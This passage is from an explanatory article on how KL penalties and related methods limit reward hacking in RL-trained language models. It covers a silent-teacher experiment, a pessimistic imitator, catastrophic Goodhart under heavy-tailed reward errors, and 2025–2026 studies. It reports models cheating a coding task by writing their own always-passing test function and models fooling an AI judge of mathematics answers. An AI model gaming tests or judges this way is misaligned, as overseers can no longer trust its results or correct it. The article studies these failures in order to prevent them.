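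The researchers had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of conversations. It chose the untrained model over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. It also rated the untrained model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher in 96% of comparisons. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat teacher was silent even more often, although its average KL per token was lower. Developers who look only at average KL per token could miss such a change.

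A budget of 10 nats allows a complete switch to behaviour that has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the model of people. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. If they are right, the teacher's behaviour was further from that of real people than from that of the model, as the theory predicts. The experiment used only one conversation set-up and one crude reward, and a silent teacher is far from a catastrophe. It also doesn't show that near-perfect reward usually comes from simple behaviour, which the theorem requires too.

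### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is an imitator that is pessimistic about what people might do. It keeps every plausible explanation of the human data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations assigns to it. Suppose one explanation assigns actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The pessimistic imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. The other 10% of the time, it asks a person what to do.

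If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. For any policy π,

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖people)

A budget measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured from people. If people would never take an action, no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it. The designer can make the true explanation as likely to stay in the plausible set as they want, but the system will ask for help more often as they raise that probability. In new situations, the explanations disagree and the system asks for help, whereas an ordinary imitator would give a little probability to behaviour it couldn't rule out.

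An earlier result by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda suggests that the requests would become rare. If you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results, the total is finite even if the system runs forever. The probability can therefore exceed 10% only a finite number of times.

Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at a useful scale. A group of separately trained networks might approximate the set of plausible explanations, but Cohen and colleagues would not rely on this where a catastrophe is possible unless there were a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. The system also needs people to be available, and staying close to human behaviour may limit how capable it can become. The remedy doesn't remove the weakness of KL limits. If people do something harmful once in a million times, a budget of 13.8 nats still allows the system to do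 it every time.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL limit can also fail when the system stays very close to a perfect model of people. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the true value of an output plus an error. The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. If they become rare more slowly than exponentially, the error is heavy-tailed.

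Suppose the chance that the reward exceeds t is 1/t² for a heavy-tailed reward and exp(−t) for a light-tailed one. A policy behaves like the original model, except that a fraction 10/t of the time it produces an output with a reward above t. This raises its average reward by roughly 10 or more.

| t | How often it seeks an extreme reward | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
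| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no KL by producing more extreme outputs less often. If those extreme rewards are errors, the outputs are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that this holds for heavy-tailed rewards in general, and that a policy can reach any average reward, however high, with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

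They prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of true value. If true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can then raise it without limit. But they doubt that errors in real reward models are independent of true value. The results of Gao and colleagues also suggest that they aren't, because the gold score eventually fell.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. They also searched directly for text that one of them would overrate. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore doesn't seem to be a problem for these models, though future rewards could have heavier tails. Developers can rule it out by capping the reward, as RLVR does. A cap does not solve the problem in Cohen and colleagues'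 theorem, where the reward already lies between 0 and 1.

### Does reward generalise further than behaviour?

Both proposals assume that human behaviour is a better guide to safety than a reward. One objection is that people can often judge a result they couldn't have shown how to reach. They can tell that a game of chess is won, that a passenger has arrived safely or that a treatment cures malaria, even if they would never have taken some of the steps involved. Keeping a system close to human behaviour rules out many of these useful steps along with the harmful ones.

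AlphaGo Zero, which went beyond known human play, is the clearest example in favour of this reply. Outside games, the result people ask for rarely includes everything they care about, as MIRI's cancer example shows. Reward seems to generalise further than behaviour as a guide to success, but that doesn't make it a better guide to side effects nobody thought to mention. Limiting behaviour prevents some of those side effects but also reduces performance. The same trade-off appears in Sullivan and Koller's theorem that capping drift also caps reward.

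### Tests of KL penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments measure ordinary reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed reward, rather than the catastrophes the theory is about. Their results differ on how much a KL penalty helps. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the penalty made little difference. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to score highly with a judge model, using penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

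A strong enough penalty can stop the hacking by preventing most of the learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a programming task in which models could cheat by writing their own test function that always passed. Without a penalty, a model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under one of the prompts. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but the model's accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. On this task, the paper's proposed method suppressed the cheating and kept the accuracy gained from training.

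*GARDO* (2025) reports a similar drawback for image generators. RL that rewarded readable text in pictures made the pictures worse. A constant KL penalty prevented this, but it slowed learning and made the model less likely to find new kinds of good image. *GARDO* instead applies the penalty selectively, depending on uncertainty.

Other researchers put the caution into the reward rather than the distance from a reference model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* trains the reward model itself to be pessimistic. With that reward, the policy did better without a KL penalty, even though it moved a long way from its starting point. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for how much to mark down an uncertain reward:

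effective reward = −β · ln(average of exp(−r/β))

If an answer is equally likely to deserve 0 or 1, its average reward is 0.5. Its effective reward is 0.38 with β = 1 and 0.17 with β = 0.25. An answer that certainly deserves 0.5 keeps its full score, so training favours it. This resembles the pessimistic imitator, but the uncertainty is about what people value instead of what they would do. The method depends on the reward model's uncertainty estimates being accurate, because a wrong score is not reduced if the model assigns it no uncertainty.

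*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model's parameters make little difference, because the reward tends to be more accurate there. This method did better than a KL penalty across several experiments. It won more comparisons judged by GPT and prevented a model from fooling an AI judge of mathematics answers.
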